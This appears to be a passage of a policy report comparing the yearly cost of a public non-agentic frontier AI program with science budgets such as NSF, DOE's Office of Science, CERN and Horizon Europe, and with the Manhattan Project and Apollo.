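The foundation's final 2027 budget will probably fall between the House's $7 billion and the Senate's $8.83 billion, closer to the Senate's figure. Scientific American notes that last year's final budgets for science agencies were also closer to the Senate's numbers. The foundation's was seven-eighths of the way from the House figure to the Senate's. The same split this year would give it about $8.6 billion, though one year is weak evidence of a pattern. The request is a poor predictor because Congress rejected an almost identical one a year ago.

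For 2025, the president canceled the $234 million for equipment and facilities, which left the foundation with $8.83 billion of its $9.06 billion appropriation. Presidents can also ask Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that the money expires before Congress decides, which is called a pocket rescission. Senator Patty Murray regretted that this summer's stopgap bill left out limits on the practice, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). For past years, the amount the agency actually had is therefore a better figure to use than its appropriation.

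### What the foundation's $8.75 billion covers

Congress divides the money among separate accounts. National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists the amounts for 2026:

- $7.18 billion for research
- $938 million for science education
- $251 million for building large facilities
- $355 million for running the agency
- $29 million for its inspector general and governing board

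The research account pays for research grants and for the operation of telescopes, research ships and Antarctic stations. The foundation expects about $240 million more from visa fees, donations and a semiconductor training fund, which would bring its total to $8.99 billion. Most of that money has a fixed purpose, so $8.75 billion is the better denominator.

The foundation's 2025 plan included $965 million for AI research, education and infrastructure, spread over many programs. A new AI project could compete for that money, but taking all of it would end most of the foundation's other work on AI.

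### The Department of Energy and its laboratories

The Department of Energy's Office of Science, which pays for particle accelerators, fusion research and supercomputers, has a budget of similar size. It received $8.4 billion for 2026, up from $8.24 billion, according to e-mc2.gr's *Congress set to reject Trump’s major budget cuts to NSF, NASA*. For 2027, the administration requested $9.5 billion, while the House committee's bill provides $8.53 billion, according to *Appropriations Update*. The request may be higher because the department leads the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for using AI in science.

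The department also has 17 national laboratories, whose budgets overlap with that of the Office of Science. A laboratory's budget is the sum of what various offices and outside customers pay it. The Office of Science funds much of the work at Argonne and Oak Ridge, while the department's nuclear weapons agency funds most of the work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. Adding the laboratories' budgets to the Office of Science's would count many dollars twice.

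As a rough guide, the 17 laboratories spent more than $20 billion a year around 2024. The three weapons laboratories accounted for about half of that. Los Alamos had about $5 billion, and Oak Ridge, which does far more civilian science, had about $2.5 billion. Much of the remaining money went to energy technology, nuclear cleanup and work for other agencies.

The Department of Energy's research and development budget was about $19.9 billion in 2025, judging by figures from the Congressional Research Service, and the Office of Science made up 41% of it. A public AI program would compete most directly with that office's work, so the office's $8.4 billion budget is the right departmental figure to compare with AI costs. The budget of a single laboratory is more useful for judging scale, because it shows how large a research institution the government already supports.

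### All federal research and development

The broadest budget to compare frontier AI costs with is total federal spending on research and development, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $202.3 billion for 2024 and an estimated $192.2 billion for 2025. Its report also breaks down the president's request for 2026, in which the Defense Department gets 62% of the total and the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, gets 15%. That request assumed $37.1 billion in extra defense money and a 41% cut to medical research, but Congress rejected the cut.

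The shares for 2025 are quite different and can be worked out from the proposed changes. For example, the request would have raised defense research by $21 billion to $112.9 billion, so the 2025 figure must have been $91.9 billion.

| Agency | Research and development, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | $91.9 billion | 48% |
| National Institutes of Health | $46.0 billion | 24% |
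| Department of Energy | $19.9 billion | 10% |
| NASA | $11.0 billion | 6% |
| National Science Foundation | $7.0 billion | 4% |
| All others | $16.4 billion | 9% |

The foundation's share is smaller than one would expect from its budget, largely because education programs and the cost of running the agency don't count as research. The defense figure leaves out the last stages of weapons development, so the total in the Defense Department's own accounts is higher.

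For 2026, Congress made small changes to these agencies' research funding, from a 3% cut for the National Science Foundation to a 3% increase for defense. The American Association for the Advancement of Science counted $188.3 billion for research in the bills shortly before the final votes, according to Higher Ed Dive, so about $190 billion is a reasonable estimate of the 2026 total.

Nearly three-quarters of the $190 billion total is for military or medical research. The remaining $54 billion or so includes nuclear weapons research at the Department of Energy. Almost any AI project looks affordable compared with the full total, but that comparison makes sense only if the military might pay for the project. The military could probably pay more easily than any science agency, since the extra defense money in the 2026 request was more than twice the combined budgets of the National Science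 Foundation and the Office of Science.

### How little can move in one year

Even a well-chosen budget figure overstates how much money an agency can redirect, because the agency has already committed much of it. The National Science Foundation's 2025 plan, the latest with a full breakdown, is a useful example. It totals $8.83 billion, which is close to the 2026 appropriation.

The foundation funds research grants in two ways. It sets aside the full amount of a standard grant in the first year, and pays a continuing grant in yearly installments from later budgets. Those installments depend on available funds, so the foundation could stop paying them, but researchers would then have to drop projects halfway and lay off staff. Under the 2025 plan, the foundation was to fund about 40,000 graduate students and 4,500 postdoctoral researchers.

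The plan had 5,800 new research grants, averaging $192,400 a year for three years:

first year: 5,800 × $192,400 ≈ $1.1 billion

all three years: 5,800 × $192,400 × 3 ≈ $3.3 billion

The table uses the three-year total, as if every new grant were a standard one.

| Use of the 2025 budget | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Operating major facilities | $1.05 billion | 12% |
| Other research infrastructure | $0.87 billion | 10% |
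| Running the agency, including $0.13 billion of support from the research account | $0.61 billion | 7% |
| Fellowships and scholarships | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| New research grants, full value | $3.35 billion | 38% |
| Everything else, including centers, education projects and installments on older grants | $2.36 billion | 27% |

The foundation's own staff account for little of this. Their pay and benefits came to $413 million in 2025, and the foundation expects $354 million for 2026.

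The amount available for new commitments depends on the mix of standard and continuing grants. If all research grants were standard, the whole $3.3 billion would be available each year. If all were continuing, only $1.1 billion would be available for the first year of new grants, because the rest would pay for the later years of grants made in the two previous years. The foundation uses both kinds, so between 13% and 38% of its budget is available. An even split would make $2.2 billion available, or about 25%. The true amount may be somewhat higher, since the last row of the table also includes some new awards.

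Spending all of that money on AI would leave none for new research grants in other fields. A more plausible project might use a tenth of it, or roughly $110 million to $330 million. The foundation would then make 580 fewer grants, and the share of research proposals it funds would fall from 18% to about 16%.

More money becomes available over several years as old grants end. If all grants were continuing grants and the foundation stopped making new ones, it would free $1.1 billion in the first year, $2.2 billion in the second and $3.3 billion in the third. A program that grew gradually would therefore be easier to fit into the budget than one that needed its full funding at once.

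The president's 2027 request would cut the foundation's regular funding by 55% from the 2025 level, and the number of new research grants would drop by 64%, to 2,100. Observatories and other major facilities need power and maintenance however few researchers get grants to use them, and spending on operating them would fall by only 30%.

Closing a program can free less than its full budget. The administration wants to close the National Science Foundation's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, which had $150 million in 2025, but some of its continuing grants would move to other parts of the agency and still have to be paid. Senate appropriators have rejected the closure in the report that accompanies their bill, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation.

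The foundation also had little money left over from 2025. It carried $97 million of its regular appropriations into 2026, about 1% of a year's budget, and already had plans for at least some of it.

The foundation would have to pay for a data center costing more than $100 million from its facilities account. A transfer from another account normally can't increase the facilities account by more than 10%, or $25 million for 2026. After the president cancelled the account's 2025 funding, the foundation moved $23.4 million into it from research and the same amount from education, each equal to a tenth of the cancelled sum. Renting chips through the research account would avoid this limit, but the rent would compete directly with grants.

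The Office of Science probably has an even smaller share of its budget uncommitted, because it supports laboratories with permanent staff and expensive machines.

Congress has more freedom than the agencies, but it also works within limits. The Senate bill that funds the foundation totals $81.1 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. It also provides $24.9 billion for NASA and $11.5 billion for the FBI. Within that total, an extra $1 billion for the foundation, equal to 4% of NASA's budget or 9% of the FBI's, would have to come from agencies like these.

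In an emergency, Congress can add money on top of the regular spending bills. The 2009 economic stimulus gave the National Science Foundation $3 billion, raising its funding for the year by 46% to $9.5 billion. The next year, its funding fell to $6.9 billion. One-time money on that scale could pay for a training run, but a full research program would need that much every year.

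## Reading CERN and European research budgets

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a steadier income than any American science agency, because a treaty obliges its 25 member states to fund it every year. For 2026 they owe 1,232 million Swiss francs, or about $1.5 billion. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) reports revenue of 1,438 million francs and expenses of 1,398 million. A comparison with AI costs can use either the member states' contributions, which measure what CERN costs their governments, or its expenses, which measure the size of the institution, as long as it identifies which.

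### How CERN sets its contributions

CERN's founding convention ties each country's share to its average net national income over the latest three years for which statistics are available. The CERN Council, where each member state has one vote, revised the details of the calculation in December 2025. Under the new rules, CERN charges Germany 20.4% of member contributions (252 million francs), the United Kingdom 15.1% (186 million), France 13.0% (160 million) and Italy 9.6% (119 million). Together these four pay 58%, and Estonia pays 0.2%.

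National income determines how the members split the bill, but not how large it is. If German income rose by 10% and no other member's changed, CERN would receive the same amount, but Germany's share would go from 20.4% to 22.0% and every other member would pay about 2% less.

The total changes mainly through indexation, a yearly adjustment for changes in CERN's costs. For 2026 it was 0.39%, or just under 5 million francs. Indexation is meant to preserve the budget's purchasing power, so the budget grows very little in real terms unless members agree to pay more or new countries join. Slovenia became a full member in June 2025 and owes a one-time entry payment of 1.25 times a full year's contribution, in addition to its regular contribution.

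The members also pay reliably. At the end of 2025, they still owed CERN only 0.1% of what was due, while CERN was still owed half of what it expected from most of its associate members, such as India and Brazil, which pay less and have fewer rights.

The rest of the 2025 revenue came from many small sources, including 41 million francs from associate members, another 41 million from sales and miscellaneous income, 14 million from donations and 10 million from the EU. A further 38 million did not come from outside CERN, which taxes its employees' salaries and records the tax as both revenue and an expense. This raises both totals by about 3%.

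### What CERN spends the money on

| Use | 2025, million francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Running the accelerators | 304.7 | 22% |
| Experiments and research | 173.8 | 12% |
| Infrastructure and services | 592.7 | 42% |
| Upgrades to the Large Hadron Collider and its detectors | 171.0 | 12% |
| Studies of future colliders | 49.0 | 4% |
| Other projects and technology research | 107.2 | 8% |
| **Total** | **1,398.4** | **100%** |

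Infrastructure is the largest item, at 593 million francs, because it covers buildings, safety, administration, and 91 million for energy and water. Staff costs, which are spread across all the rows, come to about 651 million francs, or 47% of the total. This figure excludes the pay of fellows and graduates, which CERN has booked under materials since 2023.

Computing made up only 5% of CERN's expenses, though CERN stores more than an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of collider data. It spent 23 million francs on scientific computing and 47 million on general computing infrastructure. Computing centers in other countries do much of the processing at their own expense. A frontier AI program, by contrast, would spend most of its budget on compute.

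Pensions are missing from the table because CERN counts them separately. It pays an extra 60 million francs a year into its pension fund to make up for past underfunding. In 2025 this payment turned a surplus of 40 million francs into a deficit of 20 million and brought CERN's accumulated deficit to 220 million.

The surplus before pensions came partly from delays. CERN had planned to spend 1,482 million francs, but deliveries and building works ran late, so it moved 84 million of materials spending to 2026 and later. A single year's accounts can therefore be off by about 5% in either direction, which is too little to matter in a comparison with AI costs.

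More importantly, CERN's budget covers only part of the research done there. CERN pays about 2,600 staff, but more than 12,600 visiting researchers also use its facilities, and their universities and national funders generally pay them. These institutions also pay for much of the equipment. In 2025, CERN spent just 18 million francs on running its share of ATLAS, one of the two largest experiments. A government that used CERN's budget to estimate the cost of a world-leading laboratory would leave out the cost of most of the scientists. An AI laboratory could also host researchers paid by other institutions, but this would save it little because staff are a small part of its costs.

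### Paying for a machine over decades

The CERN Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the first beams circulated in 2008. The machine cost about 5 billion francs, or roughly 360 million a year over 14 years, not counting most of the cost of the detectors. CERN paid for most of it from its members' regular contributions rather than a lump sum at the start. It put the collider in a tunnel dug for an earlier machine and received money and parts from non-members such as the United States and Japan. When its bills exceeded its income, it borrowed, including €300 million from the European Investment Bank in 2002.

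The collider still takes a large part of the budget. In 2025 CERN spent 125 million francs on running and maintaining it and 120 million on an upgrade that will produce many more collisions. At the end of the year CERN had another 59 million francs of open commitments for the upgrade, meaning orders placed but not yet paid for.

CERN's preferred successor to the Large Hadron Collider is the Future Circular Collider, a ring about 91 kilometers long. The first version, which would collide electrons with positrons, would cost about 15 billion francs. CERN has finished a feasibility study, and European particle physicists have recommended the machine as the next flagship, but the member states haven't approved construction. CERN spent 43 million francs on the project in 2025.

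CERN spent 327 million francs on all its upgrades, studies and other projects that year. If it spent that amount each year on the new collider alone, it would need 46 years to pay for it. It would therefore need extra money on top of the funds that become available when the current upgrade ends. In December 2025, a group of private donors pledged $1 billion. This is an unusually large gift for basic physics, but it covers only about 5% of the cost, and the collider won't be built unless governments agree to pay most of the rest.

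At $1.25 to the franc, the collider's cost of 15 billion francs is almost $19 billion, about the same as the middle estimate for one year of a full AI research program. But the collider's cost would be spread over 12 to 15 years of construction, or 1.0 billion to 1.25 billion francs a year, while the AI program would need another $19 billion the next year to continue at the same level.

The equipment also lasts for very different lengths of time. The table below applies the annualized cost formula to 15 billion francs, with 4% interest and no running costs in every row.

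| What the 15 billion francs buy | Life | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 5.5 years | 3.1 billion francs |
| A collider that closes after its first physics program | 15 years | 1.3 billion francs |
| A collider whose tunnel and equipment stay in use | 30 years | 0.9 billion francs |

The real figure for the collider would probably be between the last two rows, because a later machine could reuse the tunnel but not most of the magnets. In either case, a franc spent on servers costs two to three and a half times as much per year as one spent on a collider. Adding the construction cost to CERN's yearly budget would also count some money twice, since part of that cost would come out of the budget.

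### Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, has an annual budget about nine times CERN's. It has €95.5 billion for 2021–2027, or €13.6 billion a year, according to EERA's *EU budget and Horizon Europe discussions progress swiftly ahead of intense negotiations* (2025). EU governments later moved about €2 billion of this to other priorities, so the average is closer to €13.3 billion. For 2026 the program has around €13 billion, or 7% of the EU budget, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Council and Parliament reach agreement on EU budget for 2026* (2025).

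The €13 billion is the sum the EU may promise to researchers in 2026. The EU budget separates such commitments from payments, the money it pays out during the year. A five-year grant signed in 2026 counts in full toward that year's commitments, but the EU pays it in installments until about 2031. Commitments are closer than payments to an American appropriation, so the €13 billion is the figure to compare with the National Science Foundation's $8.75 billion.

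About €16 billion of the seven-year total, or €2.3 billion a year, goes to the European Research Council, which funds individual researchers in any field based only on the quality of their proposals. Its grants for established scientists are normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years, so the council could not pay for even a small training run without breaking its own rules. Most of the rest of Horizon Europe goes to fellowships, start-ups, and groups of universities and firms that compete for grants on topics set by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission could set a topic that suits a non-agentic AI project, but it would have to take the money from other topics.

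Countries outside the EU can join the program by paying into it. Switzerland rejoined in 2025, and its parliament has approved an extra 58.3 million francs for its 2026 contribution to EU research programs, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament grants millions for EU research projects*. These payments make the program somewhat larger than its line in the EU budget. They come out of national science budgets, so adding the program to those budgets counts some money twice.

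### The successor program

In July 2025, the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next Horizon Europe, which will run from 2028 to 2034. That is 83% more than the current programme's total, but much of the increase is inflation. EU negotiators often quote budgets in current prices, meaning the cash amounts the EU would spend. According to Science Business, these amounts include projected inflation over the seven years.

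The size of this effect can be worked out from Parliament's position. Its research committee wants €200 billion in current prices or €177 billion in 2025 prices, according to The Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers support €200b Horizon plan to strengthen research and innovation* (2026). The ratio is 1.13, which is what 2% inflation a year produces between 2025 and 2031, the middle of the period:

1.02⁶ ≈ 1.13

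Dividing the Commission's €175 billion by 1.13 gives about €155 billion, which is 62% more than €95.5 billion. The real increase is smaller, because prices rose quickly after 2021, so euros spent early in the current program were worth more than 2025 euros.

The table uses the same ratio to compare the main proposals.

| Proposal | Total, current prices | Average year, 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|
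| Parliament's research committee, November 2026 | €200 billion | €25 billion |
| European Commission, July 2025 | €175 billion | €22 billion |
| Cyprus, June 2026 | €168 billion | €21 billion |
| Ireland, October 2026 | €158 billion | €20 billion |

Cyprus and Ireland made their proposals as successive chairs of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. The Cypriot figure comes from ERA Portal Austria's *Presidency presents MFF negotiating box* (2026), and the Irish one from *Faßmann kritisiert EU-Budget* (2026), a protest by the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW). The academy points out that an expert group advising the Commission had estimated that €220 billion was needed.

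Research has fared worse than other parts of the budget. Ireland's draft would cut the overall EU budget by 8% from the Commission's proposal but agriculture and regional aid by only 3%, according to Euronews' *EU budget* (2026). Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, would lose almost 10%.

In November António Costa, who chairs the summits of EU leaders, made a new proposal for the overall budget. Público's *Costa propone recortar el presupuesto europeo para 2028-2034 hasta el 10%* (2026) puts it at €1.58 trillion in 2025 prices, €180 billion less than the Commission's €1.76 trillion. The Brussels Times' *Costa proposes EU funding shifts with spending hikes and revenue reforms* (2026) puts the cut at €204 billion. Both figures can be right, because €180 billion in 2025 prices is about €203 billion in current prices. If Horizon Europe were also cut by 10%, it would get about €157 billion,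 close to the Irish figure.

EU leaders failed to agree on the budget at a summit in late November and will try again on December 17 and 18, according to Europa Press' *Los líderes de la UE retomarán en diciembre la negociación del presupuesto* (2026). Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) describes a deal this year as seriously in doubt. The EU needs a deal this year because turning it into law will take most of 2027. The Council of the EU (2026) warned in July that without one, funding to recipients would be interrupted in January 2028. If no budget is agreed in time, the EU's treaties extend the 2027 spending limits, but Horizon Europe would still need a new law to make grants.

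A deal requires every government's agreement and then Parliament's consent. Euronews' *MEPs warn Costa* (2026) reports that members of Parliament have said they won't approve the budget unless it is bigger. They have some leverage, since Parliament won an extra €4 billion for Horizon Europe at the same stage of the last negotiation, in 2020. But each proposal from the governments' side has been smaller than the one before, and another €4 billion would not make up for the cut in Ireland's draft. A final figure of €155 billion to €170 billion seems most likely, or roughly €20 billion to €21 billion a year in 2025 prices. Until 2028, the right figure for comparisons is €13 billion.

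Some reports on the next EU budget mention a competitiveness fund of about €409 billion, which includes Horizon Europe. Udice's *The latest developments in European negotiations* (2026), a briefing by a group of French research universities, lists €175.3 billion for Horizon Europe and €234 billion for the rest of the fund. The €234 billion is mainly for industry, and it could also pay for large AI projects such as the planned AI gigafactories. Counting it as science funding would make AI research look more affordable for science than it is.

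### National budgets and the European total

Most public research money in Europe never passes through the EU's budget. EU governments together budgeted about €130 billion for research and development in 2024, roughly 0.7% of the EU's economic output and ten times Horizon Europe's yearly budget. No single body controls this money, so the backers of a project that needed 5% of it would have to persuade many parliaments, each of which could hope that the others would pay.

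The European total is not far below the US government's $190 billion or so, but almost half of the American figure is military, compared with a few percent of the European one. About a third of the European money is general funding for universities. It mostly pays for professors and buildings, and governments could not redirect professors' salaries to an AI project. American states also support public universities, but the federal total excludes that money, which is partly why civilian research looks much larger in Europe.

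National research funders are a better match for the National Science Foundation (NSF). Germany's research foundation, the DFG, receives about €4 billion a year from the federal and state governments, which have agreed to raise their support by 3% a year until 2030. Like the NSF, the DFG mainly awards multi-year grants to university researchers, so most of a year's money is already committed when the year begins.

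UK Research and Innovation, the main British funder, had about £8.8 billion in 2025–26. That is more than twice the DFG's budget, but the British agency does more than award research grants. It also gives universities general research funding, supports innovation in companies and runs national laboratories. It pays the British contribution to CERN, about 186 million francs for 2026, so adding its budget to CERN's would count that money twice. Adding CERN's budget to the €130 billion would also double count, because that total includes what EU governments pay to CERN.

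### Converting to dollars

AI companies buy chips and computing time at world prices, usually in dollars, so a European budget should be converted at the market exchange rate. Economists often prefer rates that adjust for local prices, because a researcher's salary buys more in Warsaw than in San Francisco, but an Nvidia chip costs about the same in both places.

The table uses $1.25 per franc, $1.17 per euro and $1.35 per pound, which are close to the rates at the end of 2025.

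| Budget | Own currency | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, expenses in 2025 | 1.4 billion francs | $1.7 billion |
| European Research Council, average year | €2.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| German research foundation, yearly | €4 billion | $4.7 billion |
| UK Research and Innovation, 2025–26 | £8.8 billion | $11.9 billion |
| Horizon Europe, 2026 | €13 billion | $15 billion |
| All EU governments, 2024 | €130 billion | $152 billion |

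Exchange rates can change these figures more than a year of budget negotiations does. The Swiss franc gained about 14% against the dollar during 2025, so CERN could buy about 14% more American computing time with the same number of francs at the end of the year than at the start. Its members added only 0.39% for 2026. If the franc weakens, CERN could lose the exchange-rate gain just as quickly.

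## Calculating the share of public budgets

A $700 million training run would cost 8% of the National Science Foundation's annual budget, while a full research program would cost more than twice that budget. The table compares all four project sizes with six budgets. Each cell is a project's yearly cost divided by a yearly budget, with the results for the low and high cost estimates in parentheses.

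| Project and yearly cost | CERN, 2025 ($1.75 billion) | National Science Foundation, 2026 ($8.75 billion) | Office of Science, 2026 ($8.4 billion) | Horizon Europe, 2026 ($15.2 billion) | All US federal research, 2026 ($190 billion) | All EU governments' research, 2024 ($152 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard project: $80 million ($20–200 million) | 5% (1–11%) | 0.9% (0.2–2.3%) | 1.0% (0.2–2.4%) | 0.5% (0.1–1.3%) | 0.04% (0.01–0.11%) | 0.05% (0.01–0.13%) |
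| Single-run project, run only: $0.7 billion ($0.57–1.9 billion) | 40% (33–109%) | 8% (7–22%) | 8% (7–23%) | 5% (4–12%) | 0.4% (0.3–1.0%) | 0.5% (0.4–1.2%) |
| Full research program: $19 billion ($9.5–33 billion) | 1,090% (540–1,890%) | 217% (109–377%) | 226% (113–393%) | 125% (62–217%) | 10% (5–17%) | 12% (6–22%) |
| Program with its own data center: $10.2 billion ($8.7–20 billion) | 580% (500–1,140%) | 117% (99–229%) | 121% (104–238%) | 67% (57–131%) | 5% (5–11%) | 7% (6–13%) |

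The CERN figure is its 2025 expenses, converted at $1.25 per Swiss franc, and the two European figures are converted at $1.17 per euro. Horizon Europe's €13 billion budget for 2026 is within 3% of its annual average. The euro has weakened since the end of 2025, and *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026) uses a rate of about $1.12. At that rate, Horizon Europe's budget is $14.6 billion, and the full research program would cost 130% of it instead of 125%.

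The safeguard project's cost is an assumption, because no developer seems to have published the cost of such a project. It covers 60 people at $500,000 each, 2,000 H100s rented for a year at $2.35 an hour each, and $9 million of outside testing and security. At 40% utilization, those chips could supply about 5% of Grok 4's training compute in a year, which should be enough for several rounds of fine-tuning and many checks. The low estimate covers 15 people and 500 chips, and the high estimate covers 150 people and 5,000 chips.

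### Three cells worked out

For a single run and the National Science Foundation, the calculation is:

$0.7 billion ÷ $8.75 billion = 8%

This figure covers only the final training run. Applying Cottier and colleagues' median factor of 2.2 to account for experiments, failed attempts and testing would raise the cost to $1.5 billion and the share to 18%. Sorting the training data could add between $50 million and $470 million.

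For a gigawatt data center at $8.5 billion a year, the shares of the foundation's and CERN's budgets are:

$8.5 billion ÷ $8.75 billion = 97%

$8.5 billion ÷ $1.75 billion = 490%

Paying for the site would leave the foundation $250 million, which is what it now spends just on building large facilities. Epoch AI's range is $7 billion a year with longer-lived servers to $13 billion with shorter-lived ones, or 80% to 149% of the foundation's budget. The table's last row adds $1.7 billion for staff, data, testing and security to the site's $8.5 billion. The row's high estimate is for a program that replaces its chips every three years and needs 1.4 gigawatts to match the compute it would otherwise rent.

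That row describes a site that is already running. During two years of construction, the program would pay about $19 billion a year toward the purchase price and another $19 billion a year for rented chips and staff. The total of $38 billion in cash each year is more than four times the foundation's budget and a fifth of all federal research spending.

For the full research program, the middle estimate gives:

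$19 billion ÷ $8.75 billion = 217%

Even the low estimate of $9.5 billion exceeds the foundation's budget. The middle estimate includes the high prices of Anthropic's short-term contracts. If those prices were 50% above multi-year prices, using only multi-year contracts would lower the estimate to about $17 billion, or 190% of the foundation's budget. A public program might not get this saving, because US agencies find it hard to sign long contracts.

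### Counting only the money that can move

Between 13% and 38% of the National Science Foundation's budget could go to new work. The shares are much larger when calculated against that money alone, as the table shows for the $700 million run.

| Budget | Money for new work | Run as a share of the whole budget | Run as a share of the money for new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | $0.2–0.4 billion | 40% | 170–360% |
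| National Science Foundation | $1.1–3.3 billion | 8% | 21–64% |
| Office of Science | $1.1–3.2 billion | 8% | 22–64% |
| Horizon Europe | up to $12.5 billion | 5% | at least 6% |
| US federal research | $7–20 billion | 0.4% | 3–10% |
| EU governments' research | $13–39 billion | 0.5% | 2–5% |

For CERN, the higher amount includes all spending on projects and upgrades, and the lower one leaves out the current upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider. Horizon Europe looks much better than the others because its yearly budget consists of new funding commitments to researchers. The figure leaves out only the European Research Council, though the Commission would still have to take the money from other topics.

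The remaining three rows apply the National Science Foundation's proportions to other budgets, which is a guess. They probably overstate the uncommitted part of the Office of Science's budget. The US total excludes military and medical research, and the EU total excludes the third that governments give universities as general funding.

The National Science Foundation awards 5,800 new research grants a year, and $700 million equals the full three-year value of about 1,200 of them. Without those grants, the share of proposals it funds would fall from 18% to 14%. If the foundation paid all its grants in installments, it would have to award about 3,600 fewer new grants to free $700 million in one year, and the share would fall to 7%. It could then use the later installments saved on those grants to make up for part of the cut over the next two years.

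### Whether science budgets are the wrong yardstick

Governments have paid for technical projects much larger than any science agency could afford, such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which landed Americans on the moon. If frontier AI matters as much as those projects did, comparing its costs with the budgets of CERN or the National Science Foundation mainly shows how little governments spend on basic science.

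The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares the two projects with the energy research that followed the oil crises of the 1970s. Each project took 0.4% of US economic output in its peak year. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculate that the same share of today's output would be about $122 billion. Their figure for all of NASA at its peak, including its work outside Apollo, is $244 billion.

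| | Manhattan Project | Apollo program | Full AI research program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak year, adjusted for prices | about $13 billion | about $42 billion | $19 billion |
| Share of US output | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Same share of output today | $122 billion | $122 billion | $19 billion |
| Share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Same share of federal spending today | $70 billion | $154 billion | $19 billion |

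The last row assumes federal spending of $7 trillion a year. The $42 billion comes from The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*. The $13 billion is a rough estimate that starts from 0.4% of output in the mid-1940s, or about $900 million. The Congressional Research Service multiplies the project's costs by ten to convert them to 2008 dollars, and prices have risen by about half since then.

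Adjusted for inflation, a year of the AI program costs more than the Manhattan Project did at its peak. As a share of the economy, it costs less than a sixth as much. The results differ because the American economy has grown much faster than prices.

Estimates of Apollo's total cost depend heavily on the method. The Congressional Research Service counts $19.4 billion in the dollars of the time, or $98 billion in 2008 dollars. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion, including ground facilities, salaries and overhead. It gives $309 billion in 2025 dollars, adjusting most costs with NASA's index of aerospace prices. Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960*, a spreadsheet for the same organization, gives $298 billion in 2024 dollars, or $655 billion when scaled to the same share of the economy.

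Adjusting for prices is the right way to measure what a project bought, but spending as a share of output is a better measure of how much a country was willing to give up. CBS News' *Apollo 11* quotes a description of this second method as "a statement of economic priority". By that standard, the United States could clearly afford a full AI research program, since even the high estimate of $33 billion is only 0.11% of output.

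The Manhattan Project's accounts also support the objection. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion spent by the end of 1945. The uranium enrichment factories at Oak Ridge took 63%, and the plutonium works at Hanford took 21%. Only 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, and another 4% went to a separate line for research and development. Wellerstein argues that the project was more industrial production than scientific research. A science budget would have been a poor guide to whether the United States could build the bomb. A frontier AI program would also spend most of its money on industrial equipment, since compute makes up about 90% of the middle estimate.

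The bomb program can also be compared with the far larger budget of the Army, which managed it. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimates that the program cost roughly $20 billion in 1996 dollars, or $5 billion for each of four devices. The United States spent $24 billion on small arms, excluding ammunition, and $64 billion on tanks. The whole war cost $3.3 trillion, so the program accounted for about 0.6% of the total.

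Today's defense budget could pay for an AI program much more easily than a science agency's budget could. The middle estimate of $19 billion is 17% of the $112.9 billion the president requested for defense research in 2026, and about half of the $37.1 billion in extra money the request assumed. The Congressional Research Service finds that Congress largely followed the request for defense research, which favored military over civilian agencies.

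Governments also provide larger sums for industrial policy, meaning support for particular industries. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over about five years for the American semiconductor industry. The $39 billion for factories would just cover the purchase price of a gigawatt data center. The act's total averages $10.5 billion a year, slightly more than half of the middle estimate for a full research program. In Europe, the industrial part of the proposed competitiveness fund would have about €30 billion ($35 billion) a year in 2025 prices from 2028. The research program would take a little over half of that.

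### What the earlier projects had that this one lacks

The best reply to this objection is that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had political mandates, which public non-agentic AI lacks. Berg and Ho assume that money and political support are available, and find that the United States could then carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 400 times as large as Grok 4's. They say they are neither recommending nor predicting such a project.

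The Congressional Research Service attributes support for the Manhattan Project and Apollo to a perceived threat, a single clear goal and a government that wanted the product for itself. The Manhattan Project was part of a war that the public already supported. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check for a project they knew almost nothing about. Congress funded Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first person in space. President Kennedy asked for "a firm commitment to a new course of action" and warned that it would carry "very heavy costs", as The Planetary Society recounts. Apollo's funding rose tenfold within a few years.

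Non-agentic AI does poorly on all three counts. People disagree about how dangerous AI agents are, and many of those who take the danger seriously would rather regulate companies than build a public alternative. The goal is also harder to define than a moon landing. A program could build a system that gives accurate probabilities and still fall behind a year later, so it would never reach a point where everyone agreed it had finished. Many customers for a safeguard would be private companies, which might prefer their own.

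In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a Manhattan Project for AI its top recommendation. It wanted the United States to race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. A president who adopted that plan would probably want capable agents rather than a non-agentic system. Supporters of a non-agentic program could argue that a race makes safeguards more necessary, but they would be competing for the same chips and engineers.

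Energy research after the oil crises is a closer parallel to AI research than either famous project. The government wanted secure supplies, commercial success and a cleaner environment, and these goals often conflicted. Private companies also had to want the results. At its peak, energy research still took 0.1% of US output and 0.5% of federal spending. The same shares today would be $30 billion to $35 billion, more than the middle estimate for a full AI research program. A program with a weaker mandate can therefore receive a lot of money for a while.

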